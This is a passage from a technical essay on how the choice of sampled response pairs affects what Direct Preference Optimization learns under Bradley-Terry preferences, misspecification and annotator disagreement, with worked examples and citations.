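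where $p_\theta = \sigma(\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2))$ is the policy's predicted probability. Each pair's contribution to the loss is smallest when $p_\theta = p^*$. If one policy gets every pair right at once, it minimizes the whole sum, and changing the weights $s$ doesn't change that.

For example, take three responses to one prompt. A beats B three times in four, B beats C three times in four, and A beats C nine times in ten, which fits Bradley-Terry with reward gaps of $\ln 3$, $\ln 3$ and $\ln 9$. Two builders each collect 1,000 comparisons. Leaving out sampling noise, they get:

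| | A against B | B against C | A against C | A's overall win rate | B's overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First builder | 600–200 | 75–25 | 90–10 | 77% | 31% |
| Second builder | 75–25 | 75–25 | 720–80 | 88% | 50% |

A response's overall win rate depends heavily on which responses it was compared with, but the odds within each pair do not. DPO fits the same reward gaps to both datasets, so with the same reference policy and $\beta$ it produces the same trained policy.

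A blind rule can select pairs by length, topic, source model, or even a reward model's guess about which response people will like. It must not use the label, or anything that would help someone who had already read both responses predict the label. The selection in Huang and Goyal's best-and-worst-of-five dataset is not blind if ArmoRM's scores stand in for human preferences, because an error in a score affects both whether a response gets into a pair and whether it wins. The selection would have been blind if people had labeled the same pairs afterwards.

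### What else has to be true

Rafailov and colleagues say that DPO inherits consistency from the Bradley-Terry model "under suitable assumption" about the preference data. The cancellation argument needs four assumptions besides blind selection.

**Bradley-Terry holds.** If A beat C only three times in four in the example, no set of rewards could match all three win rates. The regression would produce a compromise, influenced most by the pairs with the most comparisons.

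**All annotators share one reward.** If annotators have different rewards, their pooled labels may not fit a Bradley-Terry model even when each annotator follows one. Suppose half of the annotators assign A a reward 3 higher than B and B a reward 3 higher than C, while the other half are indifferent among all three. In the pooled labels, A beats B and B beats C 73% of the time each. A single Bradley-Terry model would require A to beat C 88% of the time, but the pooled figure is only 75%.

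**The policy class can express the reward.** Suppose people prefer medium-length answers to both short and long ones, but the model's implicit reward can only rise or fall steadily with length. The model will learn that longer is better from a dataset that mostly compares short answers with medium ones, and that shorter is better from one that mostly compares medium answers with long ones, even though the labels in both are accurate. A large network is far more flexible than this, but the same thing can happen wherever it can't represent people's preferences.

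**The compared responses form a connected graph.** Each response to a prompt is a point, and a line joins any two responses that annotators compare. There must be a path between every two points. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, point out that otherwise no amount of data can rank items in one group against items in a separate group. Not every pair needs a direct comparison, since the gap in value between A and C follows from the gaps between A and B and between B and C.

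In DPO, a disconnected comparison graph leaves the loss flat in some directions. If annotators compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the two groups, the loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's and of C's to D's. Training can move nearly all the probability from the first group to the second without changing either ratio, and the loss stays the same. How the trained policy divides probability between the groups therefore depends on the initial policy and the optimizer's path.

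Responses to different prompts are never connected either, but this is harmless because DPO needs only the reward differences within a prompt.

Real preference datasets connect only a small fraction of the possible responses to a prompt. Huang and Goyal's dataset, for example, has one pair per prompt, so every other response is isolated. The model learns about those responses only by generalizing through shared parameters. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, data from many prompts can jointly identify the weights, as long as the feature differences between paired responses vary in every direction. If the two responses in every pair had the same length, the labels would contain no information about the value of length.

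The assumption of unlimited data also matters, because with finite data the best-fitting rewards can be infinite even on a connected graph. Bong and Rinaldo give the example of an item that wins all its comparisons, where the likelihood keeps rising as the item's score rises. Enough repeated comparisons make this unlikely. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) bounds the chance that some compared pair has wins in only one direction. For ten responses whose true win rates never exceed 90%, the bound guarantees finite estimates with probability at least 54% after 50 comparisons of each compared pair, and at least 99.8% after 100. If each pair has only one label and every response has its own free value, the winner is always unbeaten, and DPO would widen the gap forever. Shared parameters and a limited number of training steps keep the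 gap finite.

### Invariance only under Bradley-Terry

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that DPO's solution is the same for every sampling distribution $\mu$ that gives all responses some probability if and only if the true preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model exactly. The proof assumes one prompt with a finite list of responses, a policy that can give each response any probability, and unlimited comparisons between responses drawn independently from $\mu$.

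The proof starts from the condition that holds at the minimum of the loss. Let $P_{kj}$ be the true probability that response $k$ beats response $j$, and $Q_{kj}$ the probability that the trained policy's implicit rewards predict. For every response $k$,

$$\sum_j \mu_j P_{kj} = \sum_j \mu_j Q_{kj}.$$

DPO matches each response's average win rate against opponents drawn from $\mu$. If preferences follow Bradley-Terry, $Q = P$ satisfies this condition for any $\mu$, and it is the only solution because the loss is strictly convex in the reward differences. Conversely, suppose one solution works for every $\mu$. As $\mu$ concentrates on two responses, $i$ and $j$, the condition reduces in the limit to $P_{ij} = Q_{ij}$. This holds for every pair, so $P$ must equal $Q$, which is a Bradley-Terry model by construction.

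Only the converse needs such extreme choices of $\mu$. The forward direction also covers responses drawn from two different models, as in the PRISM record, if the graph is connected and the selection is blind. Chen and colleagues say that real preferences almost never follow Bradley-Terry, and conclude that sampling affects the policy even with infinite data. The conclusion follows, but the proposition doesn't give the size of the effect. If preferences are close to Bradley-Terry, two datasets with reasonably similar coverage could produce nearly the same policy.

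The result also applies only to methods like DPO whose loss matches the preference model. Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with a squared one and does not assume Bradley-Terry. Chen and colleagues show that IPO multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor proportional to $\exp(w/\beta)$, where $w$ is the response's average win rate against opponents from $\mu$. (Their $\beta$ is the reciprocal of the one here.) That average depends on the opponents even when Bradley-Terry holds. In the example with three responses, A's average win rate exceeds B's by 0.25 if nearly all opponents are A or B, but by only 0.15 if nearly all are C. With $\beta = 0.1$, IPO multiplies the odds of A against B by about 12 in the first case and 4.5 in the second, while DPO multiplies them by $3^{10}$ in both cases.

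### McFadden's sampling of alternatives

Economists have long sampled the alternatives people choose from, as well as the people themselves. The classic result comes from McFadden's *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* (1978). A household picks one home from all the dwellings in a city, too many for an analyst to describe or compute with. McFadden showed that the analyst can estimate a logit model from a small set $D$ containing the chosen dwelling and a few others.

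Let $\pi(D \mid j)$ be the probability that the analyst draws the set $D$ when the household chose $j$. (This $\pi$ is a sampling rule and has nothing to do with a policy.) By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the household chose $i$, given $D$, is proportional to $\pi(D \mid i)$ times the original choice probability. In a logit, that probability is $\exp(V_i)$ divided by a sum over every dwelling in the city. The sum is the same for all $i$, so it cancels, leaving

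$$\Pr(i \mid D) = \frac{\exp\big(V_i + \ln \pi(D \mid i)\big)}{\sum_{j \in D} \exp\big(V_j + \ln \pi(D \mid j)\big)}.$$

The formula requires positive conditioning, which means that if the analyst could draw $D$ after the household chose one dwelling in it, the analyst could also draw $D$ after the household chose any other dwelling in it. An analyst who added only dwellings cheaper than the chosen one would violate this condition, because the chosen dwelling would always be the most expensive in the set.

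Uniform conditioning is the stronger property that $\pi(D \mid j)$ is the same for every $j$ in $D$. When it holds, the correction terms cancel, and the analyst can run an ordinary logit on the reduced sets. It holds, for example, when the analyst pairs the chosen dwelling with one drawn at random from the other $J-1$, since the probability of forming that pair is $1/(J-1)$ whichever of the two the household chose.

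Suppose instead that the city has two communities, with 900 and 100 dwellings, and the analyst pairs each chosen dwelling with a random one from the other community. If the household chose a dwelling in the large community, the probability of drawing the other dwelling in the pair is 1/100. If it chose one in the small community, the probability is 1/900. An uncorrected logit would overstate the value of dwellings in the large community relative to those in the small one by $\ln 9$. McFadden notes that a separate constant for each community can absorb this error, but warns analysts to check that the model has the right constants.

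Guevara (2022), in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation"*, criticizes a survey in the *Journal of Econometrics* for forgetting the correction when it states that any subset of the alternatives a person considered can be used. Guevara shows that for sets built from a person's past choices, which were the survey's focus, the correction is proportional to $n_i/P(i)$, where $n_i$ is the number of times the person chose $i$ and $P(i)$ is the probability of choosing it. With enough past choices, the ratio becomes the same for every alternative and the correction cancels, but only if the person's tastes, the alternatives considered and their attributes all stay the same.

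A comparison pair drawn before a winner is chosen satisfies uniform conditioning, because the probability of drawing it can't depend on which response wins. Bierlaire and colleagues use a more general formula that covers sampling people and reducing their choice sets together. The combined sampling probability also cancels out of this formula whenever it is the same for every alternative in the set.

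McFadden's household chose from every dwelling in the city, and the analyst reduced the set afterwards. The household's choice is therefore evidence about all of those dwellings, and an analyst who drew a poor subset can draw another. The analogy fails for an annotator, who saw only two responses. The annotator's choice is direct evidence about only those two, and reanalyzing the data cannot add comparisons that nobody made.

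It also means that applying McFadden's correction to DPO would introduce an error. Suppose $\mu$ produces response A nine times as often as response B. An analyst modeling choices from a large set would need to correct for sampling the alternatives at those rates. But a blind comparison of A with B already gives the right odds, so the correction would wrongly raise A's estimated reward relative to B's by $\ln 9$.

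Both results depend on the logit form. Overgoor, Supaniratisai and Ugander (2020), in *Scaling choice models of relational social data*, tested what happens to McFadden's result when the model is wrong. They simulated 80,000 choices of contacts in a network of 5,000 people. Three-quarters of the choices were confined to friends and friends of friends, and the rest followed a different rule. When they fitted a single logit, the estimates changed with the number of alternatives sampled and with the sampling method, and the two methods agreed only when the samples approached the full set. A model with separate parts for the two kinds of choice gave stable estimates. Overgoor and colleagues suggest using such instability as a warning that the model is wrong. A similar check should work for preference data. If the same annotators label two large, blindly sampled datasets with different response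 distributions, a marked disagreement between the fitted rewards on shared pairs would mean that at least one of the assumptions has failed.

### Precision still depends on the pairs

Two ways of choosing response pairs can lead to the same learned values with unlimited data, yet require very different numbers of labels to estimate them accurately. Pairs with a clear winner are easy to label, but they reveal little about the size of the reward gap. If the better response wins with probability $p$, the standard error of the gap estimated from $m$ labels is about $1/\sqrt{m\,p(1-p)}$. With 100 labels, this is 0.20 when $p$ is 50%, 0.33 when $p$ is 90%, and 1.0 when $p$ is 99%.

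Indirect comparisons also help estimate the difference in value between two items. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) treats the comparison graph as an electrical network in which more comparisons between two items mean less resistance. The main term in its error bound for a pair grows with the square root of the effective resistance between them. With 100 comparisons of A with B and 100 of B with C, the resistance between A and C is $0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02$. Adding 100 direct comparisons of A with C cuts the resistance to 0.0067, which reduces the main term by about 40%. A second term depends on how well connected the whole graph is.

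Estimating scores can take many more comparisons when the comparison graph is poorly connected. Fotakis, Kalavasis and Tzamos (2023), in *Perfect Sampling from Pairwise Comparisons*, cite a result that the number of comparisons needed to estimate $n$ scores to accuracy $\epsilon$ scales as $n/(\lambda\epsilon^2)$, where $\lambda$ measures the connectivity of the graph. By this formula, comparing ten responses only with their neighbors in a chain takes about 20 times as many comparisons as spreading the comparisons evenly over all pairs. For 100 responses, it takes about 2,000 times as many. A dataset that mostly compares responses from the same model has a similar weakness, because its estimate of the gap between models depends on the few pairs that contain responses from different models.

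Well-chosen samples can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. In another simulation, where the logit model was correct, Overgoor and colleagues drew equal numbers of unchosen alternatives from friends, friends of friends and everyone else. With the right correction, this cut the mean squared error of one key parameter about tenfold compared with uniform sampling. For DPO, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds in a simplified model that sampling high-quality responses more often strengthens the training gradient and speeds up learning.

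The guarantee of no bias is least useful for rare responses. Suppose that, for one prompt, $\mu$ produces each of two excellent responses once in a thousand draws. Both have positive probability, so in theory DPO will eventually learn their rewards. But even if a builder collected 200,000 independently drawn pairs for that prompt, probably none would contain both responses.

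## How the sampling distribution sets the answer when the preference model is wrong

Maximum likelihood produces an estimate even when no setting of a model's parameters reproduces the true probabilities. With unlimited data, it converges to the available model closest to the truth, where closeness is weighted by how often each comparison appears in the data. Halbert White published the standard treatment of such misspecified models in 1982. In DPO, this weighting means that two developers who collect accurate labels from the same people can end up with different policies because they compared different responses.

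### The closest available model

In the DPO loss, each pair of responses contributes a cross-entropy between the true preference probability $p^*$ and the policy's prediction $p_\theta$. It splits into two parts:

$$-p^* \ln p_\theta - (1-p^*)\ln(1-p_\theta) = H(p^*) + \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, p_\theta).$$

$H(p^*)$ is the entropy of the label, which no policy can change. The other part is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one landing heads with probability $p^*$ and the other with probability $p_\theta$. With unlimited data, DPO therefore minimizes

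$$\sum_{x,y_1,y_2} s(x,y_1,y_2)\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, p_\theta),$$

where $s$ is the frequency with which the dataset compares the two responses, whichever one wins. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove this for Bradley-Terry reward learning in general. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove it for DPO. When no policy can make every term zero, DPO has to trade errors on some pairs against errors on others, and doubling the number of comparisons of a pair doubles the penalty for getting it wrong.

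Take the earlier case that no rewards fit, in which A beats B, B beats C and A beats C three times in four each. If a builder draws both responses in each pair independently from $\mu$, and the policy can give each response any probability, the DPO solution with $\beta = 0.1$ is:

| Responses in the dataset | Reward gap, A over B | Reward gap, B over C | Factor applied to the odds of A against B |
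|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all A or B, equally often | 1.10 | 0.63 | 59,000 |
| A, B and C equally often | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1,900 |
| Nearly all C | 0 | 1.10 | 1 |

The labels are accurate in all three datasets. When C is the usual opponent, A and B both win three times in four, and the few direct comparisons of A with B carry too little weight to separate them.

The preference model can fail to represent people's preferences because those preferences don't follow Bradley-Terry, or because the policy class is too small to express the rewards. A separate reward model of the usual kind doesn't help with the first problem, but it can avoid the second.

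### Preferences that no reward function fits

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best Bradley-Terry reward model depends on the sampling distribution whenever Bradley-Terry is wrong. Chen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for DPO. Both proofs start by matching average win rates against opponents drawn from $\mu$, but they change $\mu$ in different ways.

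Suppose the fitted model gets the comparison of $y$ with $y'$ wrong. Munos and colleagues raise the probability of $y'$ and halve that of every other response. Before the change, the model's average win rate for $y$ matched the true one. The change gives that error more weight, so the averages no longer match and the old rewards can't be the best fit to the new distribution.

This proof shows only that some change in sampling alters some gap involving $y$. The theorem's slightly stronger claim, that some change in sampling alters the gap between $y$ and $y'$, follows from Chen and colleagues' argument of concentrating $\mu$ on two responses.

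According to Munos and colleagues, a reward model depends on the sampling distribution because it gives each response a single score, which implicitly compares that response with those in the training data. A model that takes both responses as input and predicts the winner does not need that comparison, so its predictions depend far less on the sampling distribution.

### Ranking by average win rate

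When the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, the matching condition still determines how DPO ranks responses. If draws are independent and the policy is flexible, the fitted model's predicted average win rate for each response matches the true one. The predicted rate rises with the response's reward, so DPO ranks responses by how often they beat the responses the dataset builder sampled.

IPO uses the same win rates more directly. Chen and colleagues write its objective as

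$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{i \sim \pi,\, j \sim \mu}[P_{ij}] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the true probability that $i$ beats $j$. The policy tries to beat opponents from $\mu$ while staying near the reference policy. The solution, as already noted, multiplies each reference probability by a factor proportional to $\exp(w/\beta)$, where $w$ is the response's average win rate. IPO and DPO therefore rank the responses identically and differ only in the size of the gaps. Chen and colleagues prove their ranking results for IPO, but this argument extends them to DPO.

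A natural requirement is that a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other response head to head, should rank first. Chen and colleagues show that for every fixed $\mu$ there are preferences under which IPO fails this requirement. In their example with three responses sampled equally often, response 1 is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others 58% of the time, while response 2 beats response 3 92% of the time. If a response's comparison with itself counts as half a win, response 2 has an average win rate of 61% and response 1 has 56%. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$, IPO makes response 2 about 1.7 times as likely as response 1, and DPO makes it about 11 times as likely.

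Sampling the best response more often solves this problem. Every other response wins less than half the time against a Condorcet winner, while the winner scores exactly half against itself. Chen and colleagues use this to show that whenever a Condorcet winner exists, some sampling distribution ranks it first. When no single response beats all the others, they prove a similar result for the smallest group whose members each beat every response outside it. In the three-response example, response 1 has to make up more than 60% of the samples if the other two are equally common.

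Chen and colleagues think such distributions are realistic, since people and well-trained models produce good responses more often than a uniform sampler would. That seems plausible for easy prompts, but on hard ones, where the best answer is rare, $\mu$ will undersample it. Anyone choosing $\mu$ deliberately would also need to know the preferences beforehand.

Getting the whole order right is harder. Suppose the best of four responses beats each of the others 60% of the time, and each of the others beats those below it 90% of the time. If nearly all opponents are the worst response, the two middle responses win 90% of their comparisons and the best wins only 60%, so it ranks third. Chen and colleagues show that similar examples can rank the best response anywhere except last. For some other preferences, no sampling distribution produces the right order, even though the preferences contain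 no cycles.

### When the order is safe but the gaps are not

Strong transitivity rules out these reversals. It holds if, whenever $i$ ranks above $j$ and $j$ above $k$,

$$P_{ik} \ge \max(P_{ij}, P_{jk}).$$

Under strong transitivity, the preference for the best of three responses over the worst is at least as strong as either of the intermediate preferences. A higher-ranked response therefore does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent, and so also on average over any mix of opponents. Chen and colleagues conclude that IPO preserves the order under any $\mu$. Bradley-Terry preferences are strongly transitive, but so are many others, including the example in which A, B and C each beat the next one three times in four. In that example, DPO never ranked B above A, although it came close to making them equal.

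The gaps still depend on $\mu$ because, under IPO, the gap between two responses is the difference between their win rates, averaged over opponents drawn from $\mu$. A terrible opponent loses to both nearly every time and so adds little to the gap, while a strong opponent may lose to one and beat the other. Chen and colleagues prove that shifting $\mu$ towards higher-ranked responses widens these gaps if the preferences satisfy strong transitivity and a second condition, which holds, for instance, among a small group of good responses that compete with one another while a long tail of poor ones loses to all of them. The resulting policy is better at telling good responses apart but less diverse.

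Their weaker result for DPO is that a small shift in sampling towards uniformity, or towards the lowest-ranked response, reduces a weighted sum of the reward gaps. The proof neglects a term that is small only when the gaps are large, and the result can't hold under exact Bradley-Terry preferences, where changing the sampling doesn't change the DPO solution. The table with A, B and C does show the same pattern in a case where Bradley-Terry fails, since DPO separates A and B more sharply when the builder samples them more often. Pairs drawn from a model that already favours good responses would push towards larger gaps, and repeated rounds of training could compound the effect.

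### Is dependence on the opponents an error?

These effects of the sampling distribution can be called bias only if there is a correct answer to depart from. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove that only some form of win rate can measure a model's quality in a way that respects both people's preferences and how often the model produces each response. A win rate is always measured against an opponent. The same model is best against every opponent if preferences follow Bradley-Terry, but otherwise the best model can depend on the opponent, so a developer has to decide which opponents matter.

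On this view, $\mu$ defines the problem that IPO solves. That would be fine if builders chose $\mu$ to match the problem they wanted to solve. A developer who wants to outperform a rival's chatbot, for example, could reasonably fill the dataset with the rival's responses. In practice, builders mostly choose responses for cost and convenience, and nobody particularly wants a policy that is good at beating a 2023 collection of open models. When one response is a Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other response head-to-head, ranking it first is a reasonable standard that doesn't depend on $\mu$. Most people would probably consider it a mistake to rank that response second because it wins narrowly while another response beats weak opponents by wide margins.

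### When the policy cannot express the reward

Gopalan and colleagues isolate the other fault with an example in which preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly and the data are unlimited. There are three responses with true rewards $(1, 2, 0)$, so response 2 is best. The policy has a single parameter:

$$\pi_\theta \propto (e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1).$$

The reference policy is uniform, with $\theta = 0$. Raising $\theta$ makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely, and lowering it does the reverse. The policy can't favour both over response 3, even though both have higher rewards.

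The implicit rewards differ from each other by the same amounts as the entries of $(\beta\theta, -\beta\theta, 0)$. Gopalan and colleagues analyse DPO with a linear approximation that is accurate when $\beta$ is large, but here it gives the exact loss because the normalizing constant cancels within each pair.

At $\theta = 0$, the policy predicts that each response wins half of its comparisons. The three kinds of pair pull $\theta$ in different directions:

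- **Responses 1 and 3.** Response 1 wins 73.1% of the time, so the prediction is 0.231 too low. Each pair pulls $\theta$ up with a force of 0.231.
- **Responses 1 and 2.** Response 1 wins only 26.9% of the time, so the prediction is 0.231 too high. The reward gap here changes twice as fast with $\theta$, so each pair pulls $\theta$ down with a force of 0.462.
- **Responses 2 and 3.** Response 2 wins 88.1% of the time, and each pair pulls $\theta$ down with a force of 0.381.

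Write $n_{12}$, $n_{13}$ and $n_{23}$ for the numbers of comparisons. The loss is convex in $\theta$, so the direction of the total pull at zero determines the sign of the solution. DPO favours response 1, the second best, exactly when

$$0.231\,n_{13} > 0.462\,n_{12} + 0.381\,n_{23}.$$

Equal counts give the right answer. If $n_{12} = n_{23}$, the order flips once $n_{13}$ exceeds about 3.65 times either of them, and at that ratio DPO doesn't move from the reference policy at all. With $\beta = 1$, the solutions are:

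| Comparisons ($n_{12} : n_{13} : n_{23}$) | $\theta$ | Probability of responses 1, 2 and 3 | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | −0.43 | 21%, 48%, 31% | 1.17 |
| 1 : 10 : 1 | 0.40 | 47%, 21%, 32% | 0.90 |

In the last row, DPO has made the model worse than it was before training, even though the labels were accurate and the preference model was correct. Reinforcement learning with an accurately learned reward would avoid this, because a separate reward model can represent the rewards $(1, 2, 0)$. For large $\beta$, the policy would then move to about $\theta = -0.5/\beta$ regardless of which pairs the builder compared most.

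Gopalan and colleagues point out that DPO fails here even though the reference policy covers every response, giving each a probability of one third. The failure depends on the relative frequency of the pairs. If the builder drew both responses independently from the reference policy, the pair counts would be equal and DPO would succeed. If the builder instead drew them independently from another source that produces responses 1 and 3 equally often, DPO would fail only if response 2 made up less than about 12% of the samples. The failure therefore comes from having too few samples of the best response, as in the earlier example with a Condorcet winner.

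A restricted policy class can also make it unclear which policy is best, even when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Munos and colleagues give an example with rewards of 0, $\ln 9$ and $\ln 2$, where every allowed policy must produce the worst response twice as often as the best one. The policy with the highest average reward mixes those two responses, but a policy that always gives the middle response beats it in 50 out of 99 comparisons.

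### How wrong the preference model is in practice

Under Bradley-Terry, the win rates of A over B and B over C determine the win rate of A over C, which, as Zhang and Ranganath note, is a stronger condition than having no cycles. Real preferences are unlikely to satisfy it everywhere, so it is useful to ask how far they depart from it.

Cycles are the most visible departure from the Bradley-Terry model, but they are easy to overinterpret. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which introduces a large dataset of preferences between long answers, measured how often language-model judges' preferences form a cycle among three answers to the same question. The rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Noise alone can produce rates like these. With win rates of 75%, 75% and 90%, which fit Bradley-Terry exactly, judging each pair once would produce a cycle about 11% of the time.

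Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) separate noise from real departures from a single ranking by repeating each comparison many times in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They had seven open-weight models compare 50 items in each of four sets: jokes, people in moral dilemmas about a runaway car, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They then compared the observed violations of strong transitivity with those that sampling noise would produce around a single ranking. The observed violations were significantly larger in nearly all cases, even when the prompt wording and presentation order were fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

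This is fairly direct evidence against the condition that preserves the order of DPO's rewards, at least when models provide the labels. But with enough repetitions, even a tiny violation becomes statistically significant, and choosing between two cities is very different from judging two essays. Chawla and colleagues propose that each model mixes several consistent rankings, and such a mixture often predicts the model's choices better than a single ranking does. They fitted the same kind of mixture to human answers to the moral dilemmas and found the equivalent of 2.6 equally weighted rankings, which could reflect disagreement among people. But for Gemma 3 12B, the fitted mixture reduced to a single ranking on three of the four sets, so mixing can't fully explain the violations.

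Chen and colleagues built preference tables for groups of four responses from the ratings in HelpSteer. After filtering, 4,924 tables were strongly transitive and 118 contained cycles. But they chose the criterion for each comparison at random and converted score differences into probabilities with a logistic function, so these counts aren't an estimate of how often human preferences are transitive.

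The number of responses compared at once also matters. Logit models assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that adding an option leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue in *RLHF and IIA* that preferences between texts violate this assumption. Suppose 70% of people like detailed answers and 30% like short ones, and a query offers one short answer and three equally good detailed ones. The short answer gets 30% of the choices and each detailed answer about 23%, so a logit model gives the short answer the highest reward. Xu and colleagues found this kind of reversal in an experiment with one GPT-3.5 response and three GPT-4 responses per query. They consider the problem mild when people compare only two responses at a time, as in DPO. In the example, comparing one short answer with one detailed answer gives the correct 30–70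 split.

A dataset can fit Bradley-Terry well even if people's preferences don't follow it. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the winning and losing responses to a prompt come independently from two distributions, $p_+$ and $p_-$, the data fit Bradley-Terry exactly, with reward $\ln(p_+/p_-)$. Someone building a dataset can therefore guarantee an exact fit by sampling this way, without collecting any human judgments. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also describes the reward that DPO learns in terms of the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, without assuming Bradley-Terry, and concludes that DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback may converge to very different policies.

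There is less evidence about whether large policies have too few parameters to represent the rewards. Gopalan and colleagues argue that they must, since a network has far fewer parameters than there are possible combinations of prompt and response. That is true, but a policy may still have enough parameters to fit the rewards in its dataset. A dataset with one pair for each of UltraFeedback's 60,000 prompts contains 120,000 responses, while an 8-billion-parameter model has tens of thousands of times as many parameters. In Gopalan and colleagues' linear approximation, the model can match any rewards on those responses as long as their gradients are linearly independent. Misspecification is then a bigger concern for responses outside the dataset, or for developers who save memory by training only a small fraction of the weights.

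Their experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. They trained models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, unfreezing between a quarter and all of the layers. Accuracy generally rose with the number of trainable parameters, with little gain once three-quarters of the layers were unfrozen. AuxDPO, their modification of DPO to work around misspecification, usually did better than DPO at the same capacity. But more trainable parameters could help for many other reasons, and the experiments didn't vary how often each pair appeared, which a direct test of the three-response example would require.

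## Annotators who disagree and see different responses

When annotators want different things, their pooled labels may not fit a Bradley-Terry model, so the responses the builder samples partly determine whose preferences the trained model learns.

### A majority for A, a win for B

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A over B over C, the other 40% rank them B over C over A, and everyone always picks the response they rank higher. In the pooled labels, A beats each of the other two responses 60% of the time, and B always beats C.

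No set of rewards fits these win rates. Under Bradley-Terry, multiplying the win rates around a loop gives the same product in both directions, because the reward differences around the loop add up to zero. Here the product for A over B, B over C and C over A is $0.6 \times 1 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, but the product in the other direction is zero because C never beats B. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) use the same test to prove that a mixture of annotators who each follow Bradley-Terry need not follow it as a group.

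Now score each response by its win rate against opponents drawn from $\mu$, counting half a win when a response meets itself. If A, B and C make up shares $a$, $b$ and $c$ of the sample, the scores of A and B are

$$w_A = 0.5a + 0.6b + 0.6c, \qquad w_B = 0.4a + 0.5b + c,$$

and since the shares add up to one, $w_B - w_A = 0.5c - 0.1$. B leads when C makes up more than 20% of the sample, and A leads when it makes up less.

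If the builder draws both responses independently from $\mu$, an unrestricted Bradley-Terry fit matches these win rates, as already explained, and so gives the same ranking. With A and B sampled equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, DPO gives:

| Share of C in the sample | A's win rate | B's win rate | Reward gap, A over B | Effect on the odds of A against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.5% | 50.5% | 0.21 | multiplied by 8 |
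| 20% | 56.0% | 56.0% | 0 | none |
| 33% | 56.7% | 63.3% | −0.31 | divided by 21 |
| 50% | 57.5% | 72.5% | −0.76 | divided by 2,000 |

Each annotator's preferences are the same in every row. C helps B because everyone prefers B to C, while 40% of annotators prefer C to A. A is the Condorcet winner in every row, but 40% of annotators rank it last, so B's victory isn't obviously a mistake. Whether it is depends on how strongly each group feels, which can't be determined from rankings.

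A response can win more often than another and still get a lower reward if the dataset builder doesn't draw the two responses in each comparison independently. Suppose the dataset has 100 comparisons of A with B, 100 of B with C and only 10 of A with C. Leaving out sampling noise, B wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, yet the Bradley-Terry fit gives A a reward 0.25 higher than B's. Builders who pair responses from two particular models also don't draw them independently, so the overall win rates in their datasets are an unreliable guide to what DPO will learn.

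### The Borda count

Ranking by average win rate is a voting rule called the Borda count, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below it. In the example, A averages 1.2 points per voter, B 1.4 and C 0.4, so B wins.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley-Terry reward learning ranks responses by Borda count when every pair is equally likely to appear. They study hidden context, their term for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to DPO and to any sampling distribution, provided the draws are independent. In voting terms, sampling a response more often is like adding copies of it to the ballot.

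The Borda result is only about the order of the responses. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* overstates it by claiming that DPO raises each response's probability in proportion to its Borda score. When the builder samples all three responses equally often, B's win rate is 1.12 times A's, but DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of B against A by 21.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that annotators can gain by lying. With equal sampling, the 60% group could make A win by labeling C better than B, which would cut B's average from 1.4 points to 0.8.

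The analogy with voting leaves out that a label favoring one of two responses can change a language model's probability of producing a third, similar response. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026) ignores this to isolate the effect of the aggregation rule.

### How much average welfare DPO can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how badly a model trained on pooled labels can serve its users on average. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. A user prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u_1 - u_2))$, where a larger $\kappa$ means more predictable choices. They call this number $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty. To measure a method's distortion, they divide the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve by the average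 utility of the policy the method learns with unlimited data. The distortion is the worst-case value of this ratio over populations. A distortion of 2 means that users can end up with half the average utility they could have had.

Some loss is unavoidable if each user gives only one label. With many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D = \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}.$$

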